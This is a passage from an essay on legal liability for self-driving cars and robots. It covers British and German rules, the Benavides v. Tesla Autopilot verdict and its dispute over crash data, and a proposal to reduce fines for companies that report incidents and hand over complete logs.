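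Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer first compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless. An insurer could still dispute causation in a case like the one in Santa Monica, where the child ran out.

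The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives itself, which is close to accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the vehicle does. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. This immunity removes one moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over, but it does not protect a remote agent.

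Germany relies on keeper liability, which is much older than driverless cars. The keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, must pay for injuries caused by its operation, even without proof of fault, unless force majeure caused the accident. The keeper's compulsory insurance covers this. The law limits the total for deaths and injuries in one accident to €10 million when the vehicle was driving itself, twice the usual limit. If the Santa Monica collision had happened in Germany, the car's keeper would have owed the girl compensation whether or not 17 miles per hour was a careful speed. Her own mistake would not have reduced the compensation, because German law doesn't hold a nine-year-old responsible for an accident with a motor vehicle.

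The British and German rules apply to motor vehicles, so the visitor whose wrist was broken indoors could not use either.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no national rule of this kind, so juries often decide who pays. The best-known verdict concerns a car that was only assisting its driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

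In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

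Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation. McGee's share was about $86 million, which hardly any driver could pay, and he had already settled separately. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victims the full compensation even if someone else's carelessness contributed, and the manufacturer has to recover that person's share from them.

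The jury accepted that the car should have had some or all of three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that such features weren't standard in 2019 and that cars with more automatic braking might stop for things that aren't there. It argues that Tesla is being punished for adding one safety feature without the other three, and that other companies will respond by not adding any.

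The point about braking is fair. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a hands-free system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. But McGee had his foot on the accelerator and might have crashed even without Autopilot.

The fight over the crash data may have mattered as much as the design. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that the car sent Tesla a record of the collision within moments, then marked its own copy for deletion. Testimony suggested that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months later, a technician told him the data were corrupted. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent years trying to get the record. In 2024 they hired a hacker, who found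 it within minutes in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer.

The record showed that the software detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a person at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through Angulo's truck. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 116 feet in 1.3 seconds, so braking at that point would have slowed the car but not stopped it. Tesla's lawyer said the images proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said the same images proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

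Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. Tesla called its handling of the data clumsy. One person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduction would lower Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla settles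 fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla settled another death case, over a 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, and avoided a second jury trial.

The verdict is only a rough guide to driverless cars, which have no driver to take 67% of the fault. The evidence problem will be at least as bad, because the company may hold the only account of what happened.

### Trading logs for leniency

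Lawmakers could set lighter penalties for robot companies that report promptly and hand over a full log. If the log was missing, the court would presume the robot was at fault. Both kinds of rule already exist separately. The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report in time, and the EU directive presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

Suppose a robot injures a man who is owed $5 million in compensation. The fault that caused the injury also carries a $4 million fine, which is halved for a company that does what it agreed to do.

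| What the company does | Compensation | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over a log that shows fault | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Loses the log, so the court presumes fault | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| Hands over a log that shows due care, under negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this bargain, losing the log is never a company's cheapest option. Companies that stay silent about an injury are hard to deter because they may not get caught, but that hardly matters for a lost log because anyone can see that it is missing. This works only if somebody outside the company knows about the injury, so the bargain still needs heavy penalties for failing to report one at all.

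Suppose the log contains evidence that the company had known about the fault for months, which would add $50 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay $57 million if it handed the log over and $9 million if it lost it. To remove that incentive to lose the log, the presumption would have to cover what the company knew as well as what the robot did. In *Benavides*, Tesla had to repay only the cost of finding the data, although the jury may have added a penalty of its own.

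Courts can already punish companies for failing to produce records, but slowly. In a separate Florida case, a judge ordered Tesla in September 2023 to produce records of its testing. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla produced about 123,000 pages in July 2025, four days before a hearing, and the judge found that it had deliberately disregarded his orders. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a post on a blog highly critical of Tesla, reports that another judge later recommended an adverse jury instruction, which normally lets jurors assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. Tesla blamed copying errors and misunderstandings and denied withholding anything intentionally. An automatic presumption after a fixed deadline would have been much quicker. But companies should be able to rebut it, because a fire can destroy an honest company's recorder.

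The bargain doesn't help victims by itself. If a complete log proves that the hospital robot behaved perfectly, it is also strong evidence that nobody owes the injured visitor anything. The Harvard study of New York hospitals found that even people with good claims rarely bring them. Leniency should therefore reduce only the fine, never the compensation, and an insurer should pay the victim first, as in Britain, without waiting for anyone to read the log. The log would then be used to decide who reimburses the insurer and how large the fine is. The company's report could also start the injured person's claim, so that she doesn't have to discover that she has one.

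Companies will also write their records with the trial in mind. If a log can halve a fine, lawyers will advise engineers on what the robot should store, and "considered a slower speed and rejected it to avoid blocking traffic" may appear beside every decision to drive fast. Hospital charts and police reports have long had the same problem. The discount should depend on whether the log is complete, not on whether it helps the company's case, and a regulator should set the required fields before the robot goes into use. Raw images are harder to slant, and both sides in *Benavides* could argue from the same ones.

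Small firms have the best reason to object to strict liability, which Asaro warns could confine robots to profitable markets and large companies. Asaro also warns that if victims could collect from the richest party, manufacturers would stop customers from modifying their machines. Hobbyists and open-source developers would suffer most, and they also have the least money to compensate anyone they injure.

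Insurance is a limited solution for small firms, because their own records can't show how rarely their robots injure people. If a type of robot causes one $5 million injury per 10,000 robots a year, the fair premium is $500 per robot, or $10,000 for a firm with 20 of them. But a year without injuries among 20 robots is compatible with a yearly injury rate as high as 14% per robot, so a cautious insurer may charge far more or refuse coverage. A firm with a large fleet has enough data to prove that its injury rate justifies the low premium.

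It would help if small firms shared their incident records and bought insurance together. A free, standard recorder would spare each of them from designing one. The EU directive also exempts open-source software that people develop and supply outside any business, and it lets a small software company agree by contract that a robot maker held liable for the company's code won't try to recover the money from the company. The injured person can still claim from the robot maker. A firm that can't afford insurance even with this help probably shouldn't put a heavy robot among people who never agreed to accept its risks.
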